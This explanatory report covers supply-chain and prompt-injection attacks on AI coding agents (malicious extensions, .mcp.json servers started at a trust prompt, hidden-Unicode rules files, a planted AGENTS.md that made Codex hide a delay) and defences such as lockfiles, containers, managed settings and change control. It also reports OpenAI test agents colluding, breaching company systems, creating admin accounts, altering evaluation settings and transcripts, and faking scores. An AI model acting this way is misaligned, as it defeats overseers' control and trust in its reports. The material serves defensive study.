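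According to Cursor's incident notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October and reached at most 5,000 users. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension added the attacker's key to the list of people allowed to log in remotely, then opened a connection through which the attacker could reach the machine. On many Macs and Windows computers, the remote login failed because of errors in the code and missing administrator rights. The first reports placed the extension on Open VSX, the public marketplace that supplies Cursor's, but Cursor later said that the attacker had altered only Cursor's cache, the store of copies from which it serves extensions. Microsoft reported that Anthropic's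 systems were not compromised either.

| Malicious release | Time available | When the code ran |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 hours | During installation |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 3 hours | When a program loaded part of LiteLLM or, in the second version, whenever Python started |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | About 17 minutes on Microsoft's marketplace, 36 on Open VSX | When the editor activated the extension |
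| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | 11 hours | When the editor loaded the extension |

### Fixed versions

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. It usually also stores a hash of each package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. A team that rebuilt its project from a lockfile on 26 August would have received the old, harmless Nx. LiteLLM said in its statement that customers using its official Docker image were not affected because the image had fixed package versions.

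This protection keeps the malicious package out only until somebody requests an update, and it covers only packages listed in the lockfile. Nx Console installed Nx outside any lockfile, and an MCP plug-in may fetch its own dependencies whenever it starts. In the Cursor case, the tampered extension carried Anthropic's real extension name, so checking the name would not have revealed the tampering. A hash obtained from Anthropic would have exposed the change, but a hash from the marketplace that supplied the extension might not have, since an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too.

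### A waiting period for new releases

Some package managers can ignore any version younger than a set age. A one-day delay would have blocked all four releases in the table, provided Cursor's marketplace dated the tampered copies correctly. Hsu argues that waiting was the only defence for people installing the TanStack packages, because nothing else distinguished the malicious versions from real releases.

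The outside project the Nx contributor was working on had set a delay of seven days. But it required version 10.14 of the package manager pnpm, and pnpm supports the setting only from version 10.16. The older version ignored the line without a warning. Hsu recommends having the build server check pnpm's version and stop if it is too old. A team can also test the setting by trying to install a package published that morning.

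Waiting works only if somebody discovers the problem in the meantime. The LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed the machine of someone who had installed it early, and if everybody waited a week, such discoveries might come a week later. Other discoveries don't depend on early users. The Nx team noticed that the August packages lacked the usual signature, and a maintainer's email exposed the malicious Nx Console. Some malicious releases also go unnoticed for much longer than these did. The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, was discovered after about five weeks.

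Waiting also delays security fixes. Suppose the coffee company's web software has a flaw that lets strangers read customers' orders, and a fix comes out on Tuesday. With a seven-day delay, the shop stays exposed until the following Tuesday, and attackers can spend that week comparing the old and new versions to find the flaw. For that release, waiting is probably riskier than installing the fix immediately. But most releases fix nothing urgent, and a team loses little by installing them a few days late.

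So it makes sense to delay routine updates but make exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, applies its waiting period only to routine ones. Each exception should name a specific version and be based on a warning from someone other than the package's publisher, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent. Even the project's own discussion page may be unreliable. Integrity360, a security company, reports that the LiteLLM attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it.

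### Disabled installation scripts

A developer who had disabled installation scripts could have downloaded a malicious version of Nx in August 2025 without triggering the search of their machine. This protection takes little effort, but some packages need a script to compile code or fetch a component, so a team usually has to keep a short list of packages that may run one. Reviewing each addition is worthwhile because an attacker who takes over a listed package gains its permission to run scripts.

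The other three malicious releases didn't need an installation script on the victim's machine. LiteLLM's code ran when somebody used Python, and the two extensions ran inside the editor. Disabling installation scripts at least gives a team time to inspect or remove a package before using it.

### Verified publishing

The August attackers could publish from anywhere because npm accepted a long-lived token. Nx has since moved to trusted publishing, which applies workload identity to releases. The registry now accepts a release only from a particular build process, so Nx no longer stores an npm token that attackers could steal.

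npm also supports provenance, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced a package. The malicious Nx packages had none, which helped the team see that they hadn't come from its build server. However, as Strumpflohner notes, npm still let people install them. Provenance would have stopped the installation only if the developer's tools had rejected packages without it.

At TanStack, an attacker got inside the approved publishing process and released 84 malicious versions through the project's real trusted publisher. The packages therefore carried valid provenance, which correctly recorded their origin even though they were harmful. The August attackers might have done the same at Nx, since they had already started its publishing process with their own script.

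A human approval step deals with this better. Since August 2025, someone on the Nx team has had to approve each release of its npm packages using a second login factor. The team had not required approval for Nx Console, so one stolen account was enough for the attack in May. Nx Console releases now need approval from two administrators. Approval would not have protected Cursor's users, because that attacker altered the marketplace's copy after Anthropic had released the real extension.

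### Containers and what an agent needs

A container runs programs in a separate environment on the same machine, where they can use only the folders and credentials that someone has shared with it. If a developer had installed the malicious Nx in a container with access only to the project folder, the script could have read that folder but not the keys elsewhere on the machine. It would also have had no logged-in GitHub program for uploading what it found.

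Gemini's restriction to the project folder offered weaker protection because it limited the agent but not the installation script, which could still open other files itself. A container limits both, but the whole tool has to run inside it. An editor extension running outside still has the developer's normal access. Containers also share the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A more ordinary failure is giving the container access to the entire home folder to save time.

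Isolation makes an agent less useful. To find out why a refund failed, the coffee company's agent may need the order database, the payment service and the server's logs. With only the project folder, it can read the code and guess at the cause. Giving it access to the live systems would solve that problem, but a malicious package in the same container could then reach customers' records too.

The team could instead give the container a test database of invented orders and a test account with the payment service. Most faults should also appear with these. For faults that occur only with real data, a developer can supply the relevant log entries, with customers' details removed, or grant read access for an hour. This takes more work than giving the agent everything at the start, but because access ends with the task, the next malicious package will have less to find.

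### Restricted outgoing connections

A firewall can limit a development machine or container to a list of approved destinations. Even after malicious code has read the secrets, the firewall can prevent it from sending them out. It would probably have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which used a web address chosen to resemble LiteLLM's own, and blocked the Claude Code extension's connection to the attacker's server.

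A list of approved sites would not have stopped the August 2025 upload, because it went to GitHub, which most developers need for their work. Wiz thinks the attackers chose GitHub to avoid setting up their own servers, which might have helped investigators trace them. A list of approved sites doesn't distinguish the company's repository from a new public one on the same service. The developer's GitHub token can, if it allows changes to one repository and doesn't allow the creation of others.

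### Credentials kept off the machine

GitHub's command-line program can save its token in a file that any program running as the developer can read. The August script relied on that login for the upload, and Wiz says it sent nothing out unless it could create a repository. If a developer wasn't logged in, the script might still have written a list of secrets to disk, but the attackers would not have received it.

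Hsu recommends having a secret manager supply the token only for the command that needs it. Malware can still target the secret manager, though. The malicious Nx Console tried to copy the contents of 1Password, a popular secret manager, if it found an unlocked session. Nx had already been using 1Password to protect GitHub tokens, but it couldn't check whether contributors were doing so, and the contributor whose token the attackers stole in May wasn't using it for that purpose.

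## TrustFall: project files that start programs and instruct agents

In the Nx attack, a malicious package started the victim's coding agent. A coding agent can also start a malicious program because a file in the project names it, even if the developer hasn't installed a package. Many agents read settings from the project folder, and whoever wrote the project also wrote those settings.

In May 2026 Adversa AI, a company that sells security for AI systems, published Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a report on this problem in four command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a downloaded project could start a program chosen by the project's author once the developer pressed Enter at one prompt.

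### How opening a folder starts a program

A project can list the MCP servers it uses in a configuration file, which Claude Code calls `.mcp.json`. For each server that runs on the developer's own computer, the entry gives the server's name and the command that starts it. The coffee company might commit an entry for a tool that reads its test database, so that every developer who copies the repository gets the tool.

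The command can be anything the developer's computer is able to run. Suppose one of the team downloads a stranger's sample project for printing loyalty cards. Its `.mcp.json` lists a server called "linter", the usual word for a program that checks code style, but the command does something else. A second file, `.claude/settings.json`, marks all the project's servers as approved. The attack then takes four steps:

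1. The developer starts Claude Code in the folder, and it asks whether they trust the folder.
2. They press Enter, which selects the default answer, "Yes".
3. Claude Code reads both files, finds the server already approved and starts it.
4. The usual Claude Code screen appears, with no sign that another program is running.

Like the Nx script, that program can read whatever the developer can, including login keys and the code of other projects. It starts before the model has processed anything, so neither a more careful model nor prompts asking the user to approve the agent's actions would help. A search of the project for suspicious scripts may find nothing, because the whole program can fit inside the command line in `.mcp.json`.

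Utevsky describes a slower route through `permissions.allow`, a setting that lists actions the agent may take without asking. A project can use it to approve a call to its own server in advance, but nothing happens until the model makes that call.

### What the four prompts disclosed

The four agents started the program in the same way but gave the developer different amounts of warning:

| Coding agent | Prompt mentioned MCP servers | Prompt listed each server | Default answer |
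|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's trust prompt disclosed more before version 2.1, when it warned that `.mcp.json` could run code and let the developer trust the folder with its MCP servers switched off. The newer prompt asks whether this is a project "you created or one you trust" and says Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Utevsky objects to the word "here" because an MCP server can open files anywhere the developer can.

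Teams also run Claude Code unattended on build servers, for example to review each pull request, where nobody is at a terminal and no prompt appears. Anthropic's official GitHub package for this enables a project's MCP servers automatically, so the attacker needs only the `.mcp.json` file. If the build server runs the agent on a stranger's pull request, it starts the stranger's program. In Adversa's demonstration on its own repository, the program sent the build server's environment variables, including a planted dummy secret, to a web address the researchers had chosen.

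The secrets a real attacker would get depend on how the team has set up its builds. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from builds of pull requests from forks. But the agent needs a key to use the model, so a team that wants it to review outsiders' pull requests has usually had to make an exception, which may also expose other credentials.

### What the vendors replied, and what has changed

Anthropic declined the report. Its security team told Adversa that a user who accepts the trust prompt consents to the project's full configuration, including `.mcp.json`. Anthropic had fixed an earlier bug as a security flaw. That bug, described in the advisory that Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* reproduces, let a project's code run before the user had accepted the prompt. The company therefore bases the distinction on whether the user has accepted the prompt.

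Adversa tested the other three agents only after Anthropic had answered. By then it considered the behaviour a shared convention, so it didn't think it made sense to report it to any one vendor as a flaw.

Claude Code has since become stricter about some project settings. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, from version 2.1.257 a project's files can no longer turn on `bypassPermissions`, a mode in which the agent acts without asking. In May that setting already triggered its own red warning, with "No, exit" as the default. Adversa complained that a project could start any program without such a warning, and this still seems to be true. Anthropic's MCP documentation says that Claude Code ignores a project's approval of its own servers if the user hasn't trusted the folder, which implies that the approval counts once the user has. The attack avoids the separate approval prompt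 for project servers by supplying that approval. Unattended runs still load a project's servers without asking.

According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, its tool now discloses more and stops more often. The prompt lists the project's servers, custom commands and any settings that would override the user's own, and flags dangerous ones. An unattended run in an untrusted folder ends with an error unless the operator has explicitly chosen to trust it. However, the same page describes the feature as off by default, and a user who leaves it off presumably gets neither the prompt nor the error. Adversa's testers did see the prompt, so they may have switched the feature on, or the default may have changed.

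### Files that only give instructions

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md can't start a program by itself. It only adds text to the model's context, and the model may not follow that text, so an attack through it is less certain to work than one through `.mcp.json`. But the file is harder to check, because nothing can reliably list what a page of English might lead a model to do, while a simple script can extract every command from `.mcp.json`.

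Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, described an early attack of this kind, which Pillar Security named the "Rules File Backdoor". Pillar wrote a rules file, which gives Cursor instructions, and hid extra instructions in it with invisible Unicode characters. Many of these characters have legitimate uses, such as joining several emoji into one. A model receives each character's numeric code, so it can process text that a person can't see.

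According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, a person reading the file would see only an instruction to follow good practice for web pages. The hidden text contained instructions to add a script from an outside site to every page and not to mention it, along with a claim that company security policy required the script. When Pillar asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot for a simple web page, both added the script without mentioning it in their replies. A developer who read the page's code would have found the script, but perhaps not where it came from.

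Pillar demonstrated this on the models of early 2025 and didn't publish how often it worked. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub also replied that users were responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. Seven weeks later, GitHub (2025) added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden text, and linked to Pillar's research.

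In the second experiment, an attacker could plant an instruction file without persuading anyone to accept it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. NVIDIA's security testers wrote a small program that printed "Hello, World!" and made it depend on a malicious library they had also written. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. During the build, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project.

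Codex followed the instructions in the new file, adding a five-minute delay at the start of the program and leaving the greeting unchanged. It also added a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary of the resulting pull request didn't mention it. NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes.

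### Did the user agree to run the program?

Anthropic's reply to Adversa rests on the premises that somebody has to judge whether a project is trustworthy and that the user is best placed to do it. It also depends on Claude Code asking for that judgement before it runs anything from the project, and on a yes counting as consent to everything the project's configuration does. By this reasoning, the user has authorised the helper program.

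Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw its boundary there, but disputes whether a user who answers yes knows enough for the answer to count as consent to all of that.

This objection has little force for a developer who was about to build and run the project anyway, because running a stranger's code gives the stranger the same access, and the prompt does contain the word "execute". But people also open an unfamiliar project in a coding agent to find out what it does before they decide whether to run it. They have to answer the prompt before they know enough to decide, and they can't tell from "Yes, I trust this folder" that asking for an explanation of the code will also start some of it. VS Code handles this case better, because Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* advises anyone in doubt to leave the folder in a restricted mode, where they can read the code without letting it run.

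Nobody knows how many users misunderstand the prompt, because Adversa tested only software. Its claim that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week is plausible but unmeasured. NVIDIA's security testers similarly warn that users who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading. A better prompt might not help those users much, but it would help those who read it. The old Claude Code prompt and the Gemini one show that a better prompt is easy to provide.

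A user's consent can also go out of date. Claude Code and Gemini CLI both save the trust decision for each folder, so they don't prompt the user again. Under Anthropic's documented rules, if someone later uses a stolen account to commit a new server and a setting that approves it, Claude Code would apparently start that server for every colleague who had already trusted the project.

The premise that Claude Code asks first is false on a build server. Anthropic could answer that whoever set up the automated job gave consent for it. That is a reasonable argument for branches that only employees can change, but a poor one for a stranger's pull request, which didn't exist when the employee set up the job.

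### Do altered instructions add anything to a malicious dependency?

In its reply to NVIDIA, OpenAI argued instead that the attack needs a malicious dependency, which can already run code during the build. If that code could do everything the altered instructions achieve, the instructions add no significant risk. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment.

OpenAI is right about the particular harm in the test. The finished program used the malicious library, which could have waited five minutes without involving Codex.

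The argument is weaker for persistence. Once somebody merges the agent's pull request, the delay is part of the project's own code, and removing the library doesn't remove the delay. The library could also have edited the source file directly, but its author would have had to prepare an edit that suited programs they had never seen, while an agent can fit a change into whatever code it finds. The delay would outlast the altered AGENTS.md. Codex ran the task in a fresh environment and the file wasn't part of the repository, so the library would have had to write it again for the next task.

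The agent helped the attack mostly by making the delay harder to notice. The delay arrived in a pull request that the developer had asked for, with a misleading summary, and the file that caused it wasn't among the changes. The delay still appeared in the diff, the line-by-line list of what had changed, right under the comment telling summarisers not to mention it. Anyone who read those few lines would have caught it. It would be much easier to miss in a pull request with 2,000 changed lines, where a reviewer relies on the summary to decide what to read closely. OpenAI had asked about this, and NVIDIA replied that manual review has limits.

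So the attacker gained a modest advantage. OpenAI's argument depends on the attacker already running code, so it doesn't apply to the Rules File Backdoor. Pillar's attacker only had to get a text file into a project, for example by sharing it on a forum or including it in a pull request.

### Reviewing these files as code

Karliner recommends reviewing instruction files as carefully as executable code. For the coffee company, that means reviewing any change to AGENTS.md, the rules files, `.mcp.json` and everything in the `.claude` folder. The reviewer should read each full command in `.mcp.json`, since there may be no separate script to inspect. Utevsky also recommends rejecting any commit that contains settings that approve servers or actions in advance. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice to commit shared settings so the whole team has the same permissions. A reasonable compromise is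 to share the rules that forbid actions and have each developer approve servers in a personal settings file outside the project.

Somebody has to be responsible for these reviews, or a one-line change to AGENTS.md will be merged along with other changes. A GitHub repository can list the owners of particular files in a file called CODEOWNERS, and GitHub can block a change to those files until one of their owners approves it. The list should also cover CODEOWNERS itself, because otherwise an attacker can first remove the owner and then change the instructions.

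An owner can't review hidden characters unless a tool reveals them. VS Code highlights them by default, and GitHub's website shows its warning, but a developer who reads the file in a terminal may get neither. Having the build server reject instruction files that contain invisible characters is more dependable. Teams that write their instructions in plain English lose nothing by this, but some emoji and some languages need such characters, so other teams will have to allow exceptions. Harmful instructions in visible text will still pass the check, and only a reader can catch them.

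Owner approval would not have stopped the malicious library in NVIDIA's example either, because the library wrote the new AGENTS.md to disk during the build and nobody proposed it as a change. NVIDIA suggests limiting which programs can write to such files and raising an alert when one changes unexpectedly. In a container, the team could run the build under an account that can read AGENTS.md but not replace it. The folder needs write protection too, or the library could delete the file and create another.

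### Settings that a project cannot override

A company can also take some of these decisions away from the project. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes settings that an administrator sends to every developer's machine and that override user settings, project settings and almost anything typed on the command line. Individual developers can also install a managed settings file on their own computers. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code has, since late October 2026, rejected any stored copy of centrally delivered settings that fails verification, which makes it harder for a malicious program to loosen them.

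Utevsky says that managed settings can block the whole attack by turning off automatic approval and supplying a short or empty list of approved servers. Turning off automatic approval is sound, but the list may not work as intended. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code normally combines the entries when several files set the same list, so an empty list from the administrator would leave the project's own entries in place. The same applies to `permissions.allow`, unless the administrator also sets a rule that only managed permissions count.

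A separate managed setting, `allowedMcpServers`, is a better fit. According to PromptArmor, a security company, it limits which servers can run regardless of where they are configured, and an empty list blocks them all. Entries should match a server's exact command, not just its name, because an attacker can give a malicious server an allowed name such as "linter". Teams should test whichever settings they choose on a harmless project that tries to start a program, such as the one Adversa published, which opens the computer's calculator.

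Few companies seem to do this. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's technology chief, told Help Net Security that his company had seldom seen secure managed settings in use (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*). That is one vendor's impression, though the rules about combined lists could lead administrators to get these settings wrong. Managed settings can't evaluate the contents of AGENTS.md and can only limit what an agent does after following it.

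### Agents that review outsiders' code

On build servers, the simplest protection is to run the agent only on code that somebody has already reviewed. Utevsky recommends this, along with keeping production credentials away from any machine where the agent handles pull requests. However, limiting the agent to reviewed code rules out contributions from strangers that nobody has checked yet, which may be where a team most wants its review.

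Such a team can start Claude Code with `--strict-mcp-config`, which ignores the servers listed in the project. This blocks the TrustFall route but not the one through instruction files, so the job still shouldn't have access to valuable secrets, such as the key for publishing releases or the password to the order database. It needs only read access to the proposed code and a way to return its comments.

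The coffee company still has to protect its model key, and it could do so the way Anthropic's own cloud service protects GitHub credentials. According to Anthropic's security documentation, a developer's GitHub credentials never enter the machine where the agent runs. A proxy, a program outside that machine, adds them to each request as it passes through. With this setup, a malicious program in the job couldn't copy the model key and use it later. It could still send requests through the proxy until the job ended, so the company should set a spending limit on the key.

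## Changed settings: Grok's system prompt and OpenAI's evaluations

Managed settings stop a project from loosening a developer's protections, but someone inside the company must be able to edit them. Someone must also be able to edit a system prompt or a test's settings. In May 2025, someone with access to the systems of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing changed parts of the test.

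### The prompt change that skipped review

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to people about unrelated subjects on the social network X. Somebody had altered its system prompt in the early hours of that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

xAI explained the replies in a statement the next day, which IT-Online quotes at length. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. The company reversed the change without naming the person responsible or disclosing how they had avoided the review. Grok itself described the instruction to users, but a model can invent an account of its own prompt.

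xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have staff watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources. Two such changes in about three months suggest that review at xAI was a rule people were supposed to follow, and that the live system would accept a prompt whether or not they had followed it.

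### A mistake that nobody called unauthorised

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. This time xAI blamed a faulty update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a change to other code on 7 July brought old, abandoned instructions back into use for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI said the old code had also made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

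Only xAI could check either explanation. If both are right, the two failures need different protections. A system that rejects unapproved prompts would have blocked the May change, whatever its content, but would have accepted the July update, which xAI never described as unauthorised. To catch the July problem before release, someone would have had to test the new version on a few hundred posts, including extremist ones, and read the replies.

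### Agents that altered their own test

The OpenAI test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data from the machine it was told to attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with some safeguards off, to measure the most its models could do, and on machines that were meant to be isolated. Some tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

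Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, sent three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, though each was supposed to work alone. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

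On 19 July agents reached OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. They gained administrator control of a group of research machines and created an administrator account in the store from which test machines fetched software packages. During one test, an agent replaced components that other agents were connecting to. According to a later, fuller account from OpenAI, quoted in Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

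OpenAI said the activity did not affect the records its automated evaluation systems reviewed, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). No outsider has confirmed this. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI required Wijk and colleagues' investigation to stop at 13 July.

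### Why the score stops being evidence

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could calculate the right one for any task, so a correct flag no longer proved that an attack had succeeded. The agents believed they couldn't just submit calculated flags, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

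Suppose a model honestly solves 400 of the 898 tasks, a score of 45%. If it also submits calculated flags for 200 others, its score rises to 67%, which still looks plausible. Only a score above 78% (700 tasks) would have to include a task that no model had ever solved.

OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. An inflated score for hacking ability might lead it to restrict a model more than necessary. Tampering that made a model look weaker would be more dangerous, because the company might release it with too few restrictions.

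Altered settings are easier to repair than leaked grading code. The company restores the approved settings, discards every result since the change and reruns the tests. The discarded results include those of well-behaved agents that connected to a component another agent had replaced. Leaked grading code can't be made secret again. Any model that has the code in its context or training data may score well without having the ability the test measures, so the company needs new flags and new hidden checks.

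A compromised grader can also change the model during training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got hold of the hidden program and submitted a copy. The grader gave the copy full credit, and training then reinforced the cheating.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package store from the research environment. By 25 July it had also stopped training and running the model behind most of the activity. It now requires risky tests to run in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions that the test programs should not be able to change.

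It has also expanded its use of AI systems to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This responds as much to a human error as to a technical one, because on 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' unsanctioned messages, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

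These measures limit what an agent can reach and shorten response times, but they protect less against changes made by people with authorised access. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* summarises a Reuters investigation in which sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without rigorously checking the security of each change. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools.

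### Change control, worked through one prompt

Change control is a procedure that every change to a setting must pass before it takes effect. Suppose Ana, a developer at the coffee company, wants to raise the assistant's refund limit from €200 to €250 because the shop has started selling a more expensive machine.

The team keeps the prompt under version control in its repository. Ana opens a pull request that changes one number in the prompt. She also changes the matching limit in the configuration, because otherwise the assistant would promise refunds that the payment program would reject.

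Ben, who runs customer service, has to approve the request, and the repository blocks Ana from approving her own work. Before he reads it, the build server runs 100 stored customer questions through the assistant, first with the old prompt and then with the new one, and lists the answers that differ. Ben expects differences only where a refund falls between €200 and €250. If answers about repairs have also changed, he asks why. If Ana edits the file after he approves it, the repository cancels the approval.

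Neither of them can put the new prompt on the live server. Only a deployment program has permission to do that, and it accepts only approved versions from the repository. Dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone is called separation of duties. For the same reason, whoever maintains the deployment program shouldn't be able to approve prompts.

The deployment program then hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. When the assistant loads the file, it checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check fails, it keeps the previous prompt and raises an alarm. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in $2^{256}$. An unsigned hash would be weaker, since an intruder might replace it along with the file.

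Hash checks also protect tests from substituted components. From 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got the package store to hold the agent's own content under the name of a trusted ExploitGym component. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran this content. A test machine that requested the component only by name could have received the substitute, but a check against the approved hash would have rejected it.

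A valid signature shows that somebody once approved a text, but the text may since have gone out of date. Last year's prompt, with last year's returns policy, still has a valid signature. The signed file therefore needs a version number, and the assistant should reject any version older than the current one unless someone has authorised a return to it. xAI blamed Grok's July 2025 failure on old instructions that had come back into use.

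Every five minutes, another program running under a separate account compares the system prompt the assistant is sending to the model with the approved version. It has to compare the fully assembled text, because if other code adds old instructions, as xAI says happened, the model can receive the wrong prompt even when the prompt file is correct.

Each proposal, approval, deployment and failed check goes into a log on a system that Ana, Ben and the deployment program can add to but not edit. The log can also make later edits visible by including in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

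$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ means the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. If somebody alters entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one used for entry 13, and the mismatch carries through to the end of the log. An intruder with control of the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should regularly send the latest one to a separate system.

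This protects an entry only after the program has written it. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had managed, in small ways, to make the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two findings may concern different records. The program that carries out an agent's commands should write the log entries, and the agent should not be able to alter that program.

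Finally, the company needs a quick way to undo a bad change. If customers start receiving refunds for undamaged machines on Friday night, the person on duty can restore the previous approved prompt without waiting for Ben. This is a reasonable exception to the two-person rule because Ben has already approved that text. The exception should cover only the last version or two, since otherwise one employee could bring back any old prompt. The person on duty also has to restore the configuration that went with the prompt, and the company still has to deal with the refunds already promised.

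### Who can get past it

| Who makes the harmful change | What is likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| One employee, through the repository | The approver |
| One employee, directly on the live server | The signature check, or the comparison of running and approved text |
| An agent using one employee's permissions | The same checks, if the agent can't approve its own change |
| An agent with administrator rights | Only checks and logs on systems it can't reach |
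| An author and approver acting together | Tests of the answers, outside readers or a later review of the log |
| One employee whose approver reads carelessly | The comparison of old and new answers, if somebody looks at it |

An agent that works through Ana's account has her permissions, so it can propose a change but not approve one. If Ben uses the same agent, it could propose the change as Ana and approve it as Ben, and the log would show two people. Limiting the agent's permissions helps only if the agent can't bypass the limit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. Approval should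 therefore require something the agent can't do, such as touching a physical security key.

Administrator rights are harder to contain, because an agent that has them may be able to create an account that can approve changes. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Such an agent could also replace the program that checks signatures. The signing key, the list of approvers and the comparison program therefore belong on systems with different administrators, and their credentials belong in a different secret store. OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's monitoring tool among the secrets they read.

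None of the technical checks helps against collusion. If Ana and Ben agree to let the assistant refund their friends, the signature is still valid, the running prompt matches the approved one and the log is accurate. Requiring a third approver makes collusion harder, but also slows every honest change. That seems excessive for most prompts, but may be worth the delay for the settings of a test used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

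Carelessness is probably more common than collusion. If a reviewer misses a harmful change 30% of the time, two reviewers working independently would both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). But each may skim because the other is reading, so they could both miss it nearly 30% of the time. Keeping each change small helps more than adding reviewers. Ben will notice one altered number, but he may well miss it in a rewrite of the whole prompt.

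### What publishing a prompt adds

When a company publishes its prompts, outsiders may notice problems that the approver missed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported within days of the July failure that xAI had just changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. This gave reporters a second possible cause besides xAI's own explanation about abandoned code. Nobody without access to xAI's systems can say how much each contributed.

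Publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the live system uses it. Someone who bypasses review to change a running prompt has no reason to update the public copy, so a reader on GitHub would see nothing unusual. Outsiders can compare the chatbot's answers with its published instructions, but this is a rough test. After the May incident, Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder noted that xAI hadn't clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

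If the coffee company published its prompt, customers who read that the assistant may refund up to €250 would ask for €250, and anyone planning a fraud would learn which questions the assistant is told to ask. But users can sometimes get a model to repeat its prompt, so the company should not rely on the prompt staying secret. It can publish the rules on tone and honesty and put the fraud checks in the payment program, so that the model never receives them.

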